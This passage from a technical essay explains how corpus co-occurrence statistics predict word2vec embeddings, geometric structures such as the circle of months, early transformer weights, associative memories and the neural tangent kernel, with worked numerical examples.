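The target matrix M is a form of the co-occurrence matrix. Each entry is the difference between the actual and the chance frequency of a pair, divided by the mean of the two. It stays close to PMI for ordinary pairs and avoids its extremes:

| Actual frequency ÷ chance frequency | PMI | Entry of M |
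|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −2 |
| 1/3 | −1.10 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.96 |

The factor $P_{ij}+P_iP_j$ in front of the square is still an obstacle because it gives each pair a different weight. There is no known formula for the best compression with such weights, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Karkada and colleagues therefore reweighted the pairs so that this factor is the same for all of them. This reduces the influence of very common words, similar to how word2vec randomly skips words like "the", whose presence next to "France" carries little information.

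What remains is to choose the vectors so that their inner products come as close as possible to M in the ordinary least-squares sense. A standard theorem gives the answer. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ be the strengths of the eigenmodes of M, from the largest down, and let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be the eigenvectors, each with one entry per word. Provided that the top d strengths are not negative, the best d-dimensional embedding of word i is

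$$w_i = \big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,v_1(i),\; \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,v_2(i),\; \dots,\; \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,v_d(i)\big).$$

For example, take a language with four equally common words: "doctor", "hospital", "goal" and "striker". Suppose that each word co-occurs with itself at twice the chance rate, with the other word from its topic at 1.5 times the chance rate, and with each word from the other topic at a quarter of it. Then

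$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.67 & 0.4 & -1.2 & -1.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.67 & -1.2 & -1.2 \\ -1.2 & -1.2 & 0.67 & 0.4 \\ -1.2 & -1.2 & 0.4 & 0.67 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The strongest eigenmode is (1, 1, −1, −1), with strength 3.47. A one-dimensional embedding puts "doctor" and "hospital" both at 0.93 and "goal" and "striker" both at −0.93, so it only separates medicine from football. Two more eigenmodes, each with strength 0.27, separate "doctor" from "hospital" and "goal" from "striker", so the model needs three dimensions to represent both distinctions at full strength. The last eigenmode has strength −1.33. A model with one vector per word can't represent it, because no vector has a negative inner product with itself.

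The solution also describes how the weights change during training. From very small random starting weights, the eigenmodes of M grow along the same S-shaped curves as the modes of a deep linear network, strongest first. Karkada and colleagues derived these curves without the whitened inputs and aligned starting weights that Saxe and colleagues had to assume, although their argument for random starting weights drops some terms that become small, and they leave a fully rigorous proof to later work. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as choosing fewer dimensions, since both leave out the weaker eigenmodes.

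### The comparison on Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues tested the formula on two billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. They compared real word2vec, gradient descent on the approximate loss, and the direct calculation from M, which involves no training. They also compressed two versions of the PMI table by least squares, as Levy and Goldberg had done. The two similarity tests, MEN and WordSim353, measure how well a ranking of word pairs by the similarity of their embeddings matches a ranking by people.

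| Embeddings | Analogies correct | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Gradient descent on the approximate loss | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Calculated from M | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Calculated from PMI, negative values set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Calculated from PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The first four rows score almost the same on the similarity tests, so those tests are weak evidence for any particular formula. The rows differ more on the analogies, where the calculation from M comes within two percentage points of word2vec and the better of the PMI calculations falls 17 points short. Building M and finding its eigenvectors took about ten minutes on a home graphics card.

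Two sets of embeddings could earn the same score and still be quite different, so comparing their eigenmodes matters more. The principal components of word2vec's embeddings overlap closely with those from the approximate loss, and less with those from PMI. Many of the strong components correspond to topics. The words nearest to the first component are personal names common in biographies, such as "scott", "michael" and "kelly". The second component corresponds to government, the third to geography, and about the eleventh to war. By the hundredth, the nearest words have no obvious theme.

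Karkada and colleagues then used the formula to study where analogies come from. Vector arithmetic works if the difference between two words' vectors, such as "went" minus "going", is about the same for every pair with the same relation. They found that these differences consist of a shared direction plus what statistically resembles random noise. A few strong eigenmodes account for most of the shared direction. Adding dimensions to the embeddings at first captures more of this direction, but later adds mostly noise. All of this follows from M, so one can calculate, without training anything, how clearly a corpus encodes a relation.

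### What remains undetermined, and the cost of the approximation

The formula determines the embeddings only up to a rotation, which depends on the random starting weights. It therefore predicts the angle between the vectors for "Paris" and "France", but not the third coordinate of "Paris".

Standard word2vec, which has two vectors per word, is less constrained than this. As in Baldi and Hornik's linear networks, any invertible linear transformation of one set of vectors leaves the loss unchanged if the other set is transformed to compensate. The loss therefore doesn't determine the geometry of the embeddings, and only the starting weights narrow it down. Karkada and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on symmetry, show that if one set of vectors starts as a rotated copy of the other, gradient descent preserves the balance between the layers, and the embeddings are again determined up to a rotation.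 Eigenmodes with negative eigenvalues then count too, according to the absolute values of those eigenvalues.

The Taylor approximation has little effect. When Karkada and colleagues added it to word2vec on its own, the growth of the components hardly changed, except that the weights stopped drifting upward late in training. The reweighting has a larger effect. word2vec's usual settings satisfy it only roughly, and the components mix a little during training instead of growing independently. The restriction to one vector per word has a limited effect because 4,795 of M's 10,000 eigenmodes were non-negative, far more than the 200 the model could represent.

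### Why the months form a circle

Finding the eigenvectors of M generally requires a computer, but for some groups of words one can find them by hand. In *Symmetry in language statistics*, Karkada and colleagues assume that the rate at which two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and March would then have the same relative rate as June and August. The paper calls this translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount leaves the rate unchanged.

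Suppose that a month's entry with itself is 1 and that the entry halves with each additional month of distance. January's row of the table, from January to December, is then

$$1,\; 0.5,\; 0.25,\; 0.125,\; 0.063,\; 0.031,\; 0.016,\; 0.031,\; 0.063,\; 0.125,\; 0.25,\; 0.5 .$$

The numbers in January's row rise again at the end because December is next to January. February's row has the same numbers moved one place to the right, and so on around the year.

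Now number the months from 0 to 11 and try the vector whose entry for month n is cos(30°n), a wave with one cycle per year. Write C(Δ) for the table entry at a distance of Δ months. Multiplying the table by this vector gives, for month m,

$$\sum_{\Delta} C(\Delta)\cos\big(30°(m+\Delta)\big) = \Big[\sum_{\Delta} C(\Delta)\cos(30°\Delta)\Big]\cos(30°m),$$

where Δ runs once around the year. The sine terms have cancelled, because each month has a partner equally far away on the other side. The vector comes back multiplied by a number, so it is an eigenvector, and the number in brackets is its strength, here 1.98. The same argument works for sin(30°n), with the same strength, and for waves with two, three or more cycles per year, whose strengths are 0.98, 0.61 and less. The constant vector is stronger still, at 2.95, but it gives every month the same coordinate and disappears when one measures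 positions from the average month.

The two strongest remaining coordinates of month m are therefore

$$\big(0.575\cos(30°m),\; 0.575\sin(30°m)\big),$$

where 0.575 is the square root of 2 × 1.98/12. January lies at (0.575, 0), April at (0, 0.575), July at (−0.575, 0) and October at (0, −0.575). The twelve months form a circle, in calendar order. The exact numbers in the table affect the size of the circle, but any table with this symmetry has waves as its eigenvectors, and if the entries fall off smoothly with distance, the slowest wave is the strongest. The next pair of coordinates goes around twice a year, so a three-dimensional plot shows the circle bent into the shape of a saddle.

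On Wikipedia, the entries for the months follow the symmetry closely and fall off roughly exponentially, except for each month's entry with itself. This exception is harmless because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry raises all the strengths equally and doesn't change their order. The embeddings calculated from the corpus form the predicted circle, apart from "May". Karkada and colleagues left that word out when choosing the plot's axes because it is also a common verb.

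Historical years work similarly, but their sequence has two ends, so the waves don't fit a whole number of cycles and the curve stays open. The curve has small kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that they break the symmetry slightly. Researchers can often read a date or a location off a model's representations with a linear formula because a few slow waves add up to a good approximation of a straight line.

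The theory predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, but usually not their absolute sizes. The simple derivation assumes that M has no negative eigenmodes, but about half of the eigenmodes in the real table are negative.

### Taking out the months' own co-occurrences

If the months' pair counts produce the circle, removing those counts should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They set every month-month frequency in the table to its chance level, which made the corresponding entries of M zero, and then calculated embeddings with 1,000 dimensions from the edited table. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but deleting those sentences would also have changed how often the months occur with other words.

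The months still formed a circle in the right order. The inner products between the new embeddings were also close to the original entries that Karkada and colleagues had erased.

Their explanation is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects many words at once. Here it is the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often in text about winter, and "beach" in text about summer. Suppose that the frequency of word i at time of year t is

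$$P(i\mid t) = P_i\,\big(1 + g(t-t_i)\big),$$

where $t_i$ is the word's own season and g is a bump that averages to zero over the year. If two words have no other connection, averaging over t gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\big(1 + K(t_i-t_j)\big),$$

where K is the average product of the two bumps. It depends only on the distance between the two seasons, so translation symmetry no longer needs a separate assumption. It holds for all seasonal words, and the months are just twelve of them.

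The strength of the seasonal eigenmodes grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The edit changes only 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words it barely changes these eigenmodes. The embedding must also have a limited number of dimensions, so that it keeps the strong patterns, including the seasonal one that puts the months back in their places. With enough dimensions to capture every detail of the edited table, it would reproduce the zeros too.

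A smaller experiment supports this. Karkada and colleagues calculated embeddings from a table of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month-month entries set to zero. These embeddings recovered the order of the months, but those calculated with the number words from "one" to "seventeen" in place of the seasonal words did not. So the table for the whole vocabulary predicts where the months lie, even without the month-month entries.

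### The same shapes in language models

The circle also appears in large language models. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, prompts of the form "The month of the year is January" and recorded its internal activity at the last token. The months lay on a circle, the years on an open curve, and the main components for the US states varied slowly across the map, much as in the calculation. They made this comparison using plots, and for the states they discarded the strongest component because it mainly separated names with two tokens, like "New York", from the rest.

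In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) made a more quantitative comparison for "is-a" relations, such as an owl being a bird and a bird an animal. They found that the entries of M decrease as two words get farther apart in WordNet, a database of such relations. They proved that when this holds exactly on a regular tree, the leading eigenmodes that split the tree are ordered from the coarsest split to the finest. In a small tree of organisms, the second eigenmode separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They sampled many trees of 15 words and compared the predicted eigenmodes with those of word2vec-type embeddings and of Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token. Both matched the prediction much better than when the words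 were shuffled.

Park and colleagues proposed that language models represent the step from "animal" to "bird" at a right angle to "animal" because this lets a model change the kind of animal without affecting whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in embeddings calculated from a simple decay curve, without using a language model. The right angles may still be useful to a language model, but their usefulness isn't needed to explain why they occur.

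None of this predicts the weights of a language model. In word2vec, the embeddings are the weights, so a formula for the embeddings gives the weights directly. In Gemma, the circle of months is a pattern in the activity that billions of weights produce together, and very different weights could produce the same circle. The unembedding vectors are themselves weights, but the match concerns only how small groups of them lie relative to each other, after rescaling, and doesn't determine the rest of the matrix. There is also no derivation of a trained transformer from M, which Nava and Wyart call a challenge for the field.

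Context is one reason why it is hard. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma only the names of the months, "May" stayed out of its place on the circle in every layer. In the full prompt, where "May" could only be a month, it moved towards that place over successive layers. A fixed table with one row per word can't reproduce this.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, predicted how the average representation of each common token changes from layer to layer. They used the model's trained weights for everything except the attention pattern, which determines how much information moves between tokens, and replaced that pattern with a fixed table. A table of the model's own average attention gave accurate predictions in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. A table of co-occurrence counts was less accurate,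 but it was better than the other substitutes they tried.

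## Transformer weights early in training

Im and colleagues derived the weights of a simplified transformer in its first training steps from corpus statistics, much as has been done for word2vec. Their predictions match the weights produced by gradient descent very closely while the model has learned little. It is less clear how much of this carries over to fully trained models.

### Attention, value and output matrices

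A transformer processes a text one token at a time and predicts the next token at each position. In this model, each token is a whole word. Each position starts with a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the slot for its word and 0 everywhere else.

In each layer, an attention matrix scores how relevant every word so far is to the current word. A short list of positional weights adds a score that depends on how far back the word is, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. A value matrix transforms the vectors of these words, and the layer adds the average of the transformed vectors, weighted by the shares, to the vector at the current position. After the last layer, the output matrix turns that vector into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and a second softmax turns them into probabilities for the next word.

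Most transformers also have MLP layers, small networks that process each position separately. Im and colleagues left these out.

### Why the first updates are word counts

Suppose that all weights start at zero. The attention layers then add nothing, and the model gives each of the N words in its vocabulary a probability of 1/N. As in a linear network, the gradient for the output matrix comes from the average product of the error and the input. Here the input is the current word, and the error is the actual next word minus 1/N for every word. One step of gradient descent therefore sets the output matrix to ηB, where

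$$B_{ij} = P(i,j) - \frac{P(i)}{N}.$$

P(i) is the frequency of word i, and P(i,j) is the share of adjacent word pairs, or bigrams, that consist of i followed by j. Im and colleagues call B the bigram mapping. Its baseline is a uniform prediction, because an untrained model gives every word equal probability. Word2vec's target matrix instead compared each pair's frequency with the rate expected by chance.

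While the weights are small, the predictions stay close to uniform and each step adds nearly the same matrix. After s steps, the output matrix is therefore approximately sηB.

For example, take a text with only three words, in which "chase" always follows "cats" and "dogs", while "cats" follows "chase" 60% of the time and "dogs" 40%. The word frequencies are then 0.3 for "cats", 0.2 for "dogs" and 0.5 for "chase". With the words in that order, rows for the current word and columns for the next, the bigram mapping is

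$$B = \begin{pmatrix} -0.100 & -0.100 & 0.200 \\ -0.067 & -0.067 & 0.133 \\ 0.133 & 0.033 & -0.167 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives these output weights after three steps:

$$3 \times 0.1 \times B = \begin{pmatrix} -0.03 & -0.03 & 0.06 \\ -0.02 & -0.02 & 0.04 \\ 0.04 & 0.01 & -0.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Actual gradient descent on the output matrix alone gives the same numbers to within 2%. But the model has hardly learned anything yet. After "cats" it gives "chase" a probability of 35%, up from 33% at the start, although the correct probability is 100%.

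The example also shows why the formula becomes inaccurate later in training. "Chase" follows "dogs" as reliably as it follows "cats", but its weight is a third smaller after "dogs" because "dogs" is a rarer word. With enough training, this effect of frequency disappears. After "chase", the score for "cats" should exceed the score for "dogs" by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, however common "chase" is. In the formula, this gap grows by 0.01 per step, so it passes 0.41 after about 40 steps and keeps growing. Early and late weights are different functions of the same counts, as in the linear model with two inputs.

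### The value and attention matrices

The error signal reaches the value matrices only through the output matrix. Since the output matrix is zero at the start, the value matrices don't change until the second step. The gradient for the attention matrices contains both the output and the value weights, so the attention matrices don't change until the third step.

Two more corpus statistics appear in these later updates. One is the interchangeability mapping, $B^\top B$, which compares two words by the words that come directly before them. In the toy text, it is 0.019 for "cats" and "dogs", which both follow "chase", and −0.051 for "cats" and "chase". In a collection of children's stories, the words that score high with "happy" include "excited" and "proud", but also "sad", which fits into the same places in a sentence.

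The context mapping, Φ, covers text further back. Its entry for words i and j measures how much of the text before word i consists of word j, weighted by how common i is and shifted so that each column sums to zero. In the stories, "pond", "lake" and "boat" score highly as context for "fish".

The value matrix is approximately a multiple of $\Phi^\top B^\top$. This is hard to interpret by itself, but multiplying it by the output matrix gives a multiple of $\Phi^\top B^\top B$. When the model attends to "pond", it therefore raises the scores of words that tend to occur somewhere after "pond", such as "fish", and of words interchangeable with them.

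The attention matrix takes more steps to calculate:

1. For each position in the corpus, look up the next word and every word so far in the table $B^\top B\,\Phi$. The entry is high if the earlier word often occurs before words like the next one.
2. Subtract the average over all the words so far, and divide by their number.
3. Credit each result to the pair formed by the current word and the earlier word, and average over the corpus.

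The resulting matrix, Q, makes "small" attend more to "pond" in "the pond had many small fish", because "pond" helps to predict the next word, "fish". Averaging the same scores by distance instead of by word gives the positional weights. Q is still a data statistic, but it is of higher order than the other two matrices because it depends on how often the current word, the next word and an earlier word occur together.

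| Weights | First change | Approximate value after s steps |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | Step 1 | $s\,\eta\, B$ |
| Value matrix of each layer | Step 2 | $\binom{s}{2}\eta^2\, \Phi^\top B^\top$ |
| Attention matrix of each layer | Step 3 | $\left(3\binom{s}{4} + 2\binom{s}{3}\right)\eta^4\, Q$ |

### How far the guarantee reaches

Im and colleagues proved bounds on the errors of these formulas, for zero starting weights and for sufficiently small random ones. For the output matrix, the bound is

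$$\lVert W_O - s\eta B\rVert \le 3s^2\eta^2 \quad\text{if}\quad s \le \frac{1}{\eta}\min\!\left(\frac{5}{8\sqrt{T}},\, \frac{1}{12L}\right),$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries, T is the length of the training sequences and L is the number of layers. The proof also assumes at least 500 words in the vocabulary, sequences of at least 60 words, and gradients computed on the full dataset.

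In the paper's main experiment, with sequences of 200 words, three layers and a learning rate of 0.005, this covers only the first five steps, while a single pass through the data takes 32. For the attention matrix, the bound is too loose to be useful at these settings. After five steps it permits an error of about $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$, but the predicted matrix is only $2.2 \times 10^{-8}$ times Q. The permitted error would be smaller than the prediction only if Q had a norm above 1,000, and Q is an average of products of small frequencies. So the evidence that the attention formula works comes from the experiments.

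### The test on children's stories

Im and colleagues tested the formulas on TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories, with the vocabulary limited to its 3,000 most common words. They trained a three-layer model on 65,536 stories for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. They used cosine similarity to measure how well the weights matched the formulas. It is 1 for matrices that are positive multiples of each other and around 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the test with 10 epochs of training and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, many of them parts of words.

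| Weights | Lowest similarity, 3,000 words | Lowest similarity, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| Value | 0.9992 | 0.9988 |
| Output | 0.9985 | 0.9979 |

These numbers are remarkable given that the theorem guarantees only five steps. But cosine similarity compares only the directions of the matrices, so it doesn't test their predicted sizes, and the low learning rate of 0.005 kept the model close to its initial weights.

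A second run used a learning rate of 0.05, ten times that of the first, for the same number of steps. The first run's near-perfect scores therefore correspond to roughly the first ten epochs of the second. In the second run, all similarities were still at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. The loss fell from 8.00, equivalent to guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing among about 210 equally likely words. This is a large improvement, but the loss is still far too high for the model to write a story.

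Im and colleagues also removed the part of each trained matrix in the second run that lies along its predicted direction. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, slightly worse than uniform guessing. Removing it from the value matrices, one layer at a time, raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53. Removing it from the attention matrices never raised the loss above 5.36. This fits the theory, in which the attention weights grow last and stay smallest. It also means that the accurately predicted part of the attention weights contributes almost nothing to the model's predictions at this stage.

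### The comparison with Pythia

Pythia-1.4B is an open language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and its developers released copies saved at many points during training. It has MLP layers, several attention heads per layer (separate attention mechanisms that work in parallel) and learned embeddings instead of one-hot vectors. Its matrices therefore don't have one row per word, which prevents a direct comparison with the formulas.

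Im and colleagues compared correlations between tokens instead. They fed each token to the model on its own, recorded its vector at every layer, and calculated how similar the vectors of different tokens were. They compared these similarities with those calculated from the predicted value matrix, using 100,000 samples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For attention, they averaged the heads of each layer, translated the result into scores between tokens, and made a similar comparison with Q.

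Early in training, the agreement was very strong for the token vectors in all layers and for attention in all but the first layer. It then faded gradually, starting in the earlier layers. Statistics from a second collection of web pages, FineWeb, gave very similar results. Leaving out each layer's MLP output made little difference except in the first layer, so the missing MLPs may matter less at this stage than one might expect.

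The comparison shows that a realistic model's early representations reflect the predicted associations, but as with the circle of months in Gemma, this does not amount to predicting the model's weights. The theorem also predicts the same attention and value matrices for every layer, but Pythia's layers soon diverged. Of the three layers whose individual heads Im and colleagues examined, the middle one specialized fastest. The formulas do not determine which layer or head will perform which function.

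### Learned embeddings

One-hot vectors make the formulas readable, but they are impractical. Every matrix in the TinyStories model has 9 million entries, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens each would have 2.5 billion. Practical models give each token a much shorter learned vector, which changes during training along with the other weights.

*Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) analyses how these vectors change when training starts from small weights. The most direct part of the update moves a token's embedding towards the average output vector of the tokens that follow it, at a rate proportional to the token's frequency. Bigram counts therefore still drive the first updates, but the output vectors they combine start from random values.

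Yao and colleagues tested whether tokens with similar next-token frequencies had similar embeddings in a transformer with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 billion tokens. Across the 200 most common tokens, the correlation between the two kinds of similarity rose quickly from near zero to a peak at the beginning of training. It then declined to a stable level above zero as statistics involving more context began to influence the embeddings.

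With learned embeddings, the first structure to appear can be simpler than a table of bigrams. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer in which all embeddings first line up along a single direction, with lengths proportional to how common the tokens are. The attention weights barely change during this stage, but then they grow and attention focuses on the most common tokens. Changes in the embeddings later weaken that focus, and a new direction appears. Chen and colleagues saw similar cycles of focus and dilution on TinyStories and Wikipedia text.

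The architecture explains part of the difference from Im and colleagues' result. Chen and colleagues' model has no direct path from the current token to the output. Everything passes through attention, which at first averages over the whole sequence, so the model can initially learn only overall frequencies. The learned embeddings also matter because they make the path from input to output a product of two matrices. In deep linear networks, such a product learned the strongest mode first, so the modes of B should appear one after another, whereas the one-hot model adds the whole table at every step.

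### Whether early associations last

Im and colleagues argue that their results matter beyond the start of training because early associations persist and help with later learning. If a model already associates "fish" with "pond", they expect this to help it learn to complete longer sentences about ponds. They also cite earlier studies in which abilities that appeared early in training remained until the end.

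The claim that the early associations persist is fairly well supported. The similarities were above 0.7 after 100 epochs, and Yao and colleagues' correlation settled at a nonzero level. The claim that these associations anchor later learning is more of a conjecture, because nobody has trained a comparable language model without them to see whether it learns more slowly.

Pair counts hinder early learning on at least one task. Yao and colleagues trained small networks to add two numbers modulo N, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by N. Every remainder is equally common for each first number, so the pair counts contain no information about the answer. The embeddings of all the numbers therefore first moved in nearly the same direction, which made them harder to tell apart. Networks with frozen random embeddings initially learned faster than networks with trainable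 ones. Pair counts are much more informative in language than in modular arithmetic, so I expect anchoring to help there, but how much is an open question.

### Weights as associative memories

The idea that transformer weights store pairs of tokens is older than these formulas. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, treated each weight matrix as an associative memory, a matrix that returns one item when given another. Let $u_i$ be the input vector of token i and $v_j$ the output vector of token j. The memory is

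$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top ,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the association. If the vectors have length one and are all at right angles, then $v_j^\top W u_i$ gives back exactly $\alpha_{ij}$. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so they work almost as well. With 128 dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is about 0.09.

Bietti and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a single matrix with frozen embeddings always produces weights of this form, plus a multiple of the starting weights. If the matrix starts at zero, the strengths after one step are $\alpha_{ij} = \eta B_{ij}$, the same bigram mapping as before. The one-hot assumption is therefore less restrictive than it looks for this matrix. Frozen random embeddings store the same table in fewer dimensions, though the entries interfere somewhat. For a fully trained memory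 of bigrams, Bietti and colleagues proposed strengths equal to the log probability that j follows i, which would give the gap of 0.41 in the toy example.

Their experiments also show how layers can come to differ. They generated sequences of characters from the bigram frequencies in Shakespeare, except that certain trigger characters each had a fixed successor, which was chosen anew for each sequence. To predict the successor, the model had to find where the trigger last appeared and copy the character after it. Two-layer transformers got at least 95% of these predictions right, and one-layer transformers about 55%.

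The two-layer models used an induction head, in which the first layer marks each position with the character before it and the second layer finds the position whose mark matches the current character. Bietti and colleagues wrote down the associations each matrix would need for this, then checked during training how many of them a simplified model could retrieve. The model learned the general bigrams quickly and the induction head more slowly. The head's output matrix had to learn its associations before the attention matrices could learn theirs.

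This is the same order as in Im and colleagues' formulas, but here the two attention layers end up with different contents. This result relies on a synthetic task and a model with frozen embeddings and value matrices. Im and colleagues trained all the weights together on natural text, but their formulas only cover the part of training before the layers' contents differ.

Later work has applied the idea to facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) treats both the attention weights and the MLP weights as memories. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyses gradient descent on a limited number of examples. It notes that random embeddings let a model store nearly as many facts as it has parameters, while embeddings at exact right angles, such as one-hot vectors, fall short of the best capacity. *Muon Learns Facts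 Better* (2026) examines how the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, affects how a model learns facts. Im and colleagues' formulas assume plain gradient descent, and a different optimizer would produce different weights from the same counts.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic challenge in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained transformers to memorize a graph in which many paths of equal length lead from one root. The training data contained every link, plus complete paths to some endpoints. The models then had to produce the paths to the other endpoints.

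The models learned to choose the right first step from the root, even on very large graphs. This should be extremely hard to learn with a lookup table of links, because the model has to chain many lookups and the training data gave no help with the intermediate ones. The models' embeddings had arranged the points by distance in the graph, including points that never occurred together in training.

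Pair counts could still predict this geometry. In its simplest version, the embeddings come from the leading eigenvectors of the table of links, similar to how the months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed the months' co-occurrences with one another. But the associative-memory formula with frozen embeddings would not predict the geometry at all. Noroozizadeh and colleagues studied a much simpler two-layer model and traced the geometry to how it learns strong eigenmodes. They could not explain why transformers learn this geometry instead of a lookup table, which would fit the training data equally well.

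## The kernel account: predicting the learned function instead of the weights

Im and colleagues' formulas lose accuracy as a transformer's weights move away from their starting values. In some training setups, the weights stay close to those values even though the network learns its task, so a theory built around the starting weights can cover all of training. The final weights are then nearly the same as the random starting weights and contain little information about the data, so the kernel account predicts the learned function instead.

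### Kernel regression

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$K(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2\sigma^2},$$

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls.

Kernel regression predicts the target at a new input by adding up its similarities to the training inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient:

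$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

The coefficients have to make the predictions correct on the training examples. This gives one linear equation per example. Suppose that σ = 1 and that the training inputs 0 and 2 have targets 1 and 3. The similarity between the two inputs is 0.135, so the equations are

$$a_1 + 0.135\,a_2 = 1, \qquad 0.135\,a_1 + a_2 = 3,$$

and the solution is about (0.605, 2.918). A new input at 1 has a similarity of 0.607 to both training inputs, so the prediction is 0.607 × (0.605 + 2.918) = 2.14. At 6, the prediction is almost zero, because neither training input is similar.

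Many versions add a small number δ, the ridge parameter, to each training input's similarity with itself. This shrinks the coefficients, much as weight decay shrinks weights.

Kernel regression therefore has a closed-form solution, but its equations contain every training example. Reducing them to a short summary of the data takes another step.

### The neural tangent kernel

To get from a network to a kernel, let θ stand for all the network's weights and θ₀ for their starting values. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output at input x, rather than of the loss, taken at the starting weights. As long as the weights stay close to θ₀,

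$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + g(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is the linearized network. It is linear in the weights, but it can still be a complicated function of the input.

Now take one gradient step on a single example x′, where the target minus the output is e. The weights change by ηe g(x′), so the output at any other input x changes by ηe g(x)·g(x′). The factor

$$K(x,x') = g(x)\cdot g(x')$$

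is a similarity score. It is large when the outputs at x and x′ depend on the same weights in the same way, so that training on one input also changes the output for the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced this kernel and its name. If one trains the linearized network to completion on the squared error with small steps, the result is kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, applied to the difference between the targets and the network's starting outputs.

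The kernel account describes the real network only if the kernel stays fixed during training. For example, a single ReLU neuron with incoming weight b and outgoing weight a outputs a·max(bx, 0). If b and the inputs are positive, the derivatives with respect to a and b are bx and ax, so the kernel for inputs x and x′ is (a² + b²)xx′. This kernel changes whenever training changes a² + b².

### Why width can freeze the kernel

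In a network with n such neurons side by side, the starting weights have size about 1, and the output is the sum of the neurons' outputs multiplied by $1/\sqrt{n}$. If every outgoing weight changes by a small amount d in the direction that helps, the output changes by about $\sqrt{n}\,d$. To change the output by 1, each weight therefore has to move by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.01 in a network with 10,000 neurons. The network can thus learn its task while the kernel barely changes, which is called the lazy regime.

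Width also removes most of the kernel's randomness, because the kernel becomes an average over many neurons and is nearly the same for every random draw of the starting weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that, for fully connected networks of any fixed depth, the kernel approaches a fixed function as the width grows and stays there during training. This limit depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. The network's starting output is still random and can affect its final predictions outside the training set.

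Multiplying the sum by $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$ puts the network in the feature-learning regime. A change of d in every outgoing weight now changes the output by only about d, so the weights have to move by about as much as their starting size, however wide the network is. The hidden neurons come to respond to different inputs, and the kernel changes with them.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that in a broad family of scalings, every stable, nontrivial infinite-width limit either has a fixed kernel or learns features, but not both. The standard scaling gives a fixed kernel. In their tests on word2vec, the feature-learning limit outperformed the kernel limits. This is expected because the embeddings are weights, and they can't encode which words occur together if they hardly move from their random starting values.

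### The same network in both regimes

Models that aren't very wide can also train lazily. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough number α. Over a fixed stretch of suitably rescaled training time, the distance the weights move shrinks in proportion to 1/α.

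In a 2026 paper on a theory of deep learning, Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment of this kind. They trained a student network with 200 hidden neurons to match a teacher network with three hidden neurons on two-dimensional inputs. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grew and gathered around the directions of the teacher's neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. You could read the three directions that matter for the task from the first student's weights, but the second student's weights would look almost as random as before training.

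Chizat and colleagues originally produced the contrast by changing the size of the starting weights. In their experiment with 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 training examples and 50 student neurons, test error rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearized model.

The weights of a lazy network do contain what it has learned, but in tiny changes spread over all of them. For the linearized network, these changes are

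$$\theta-\theta_0 = \sum_i a_i\,g(x_i),$$

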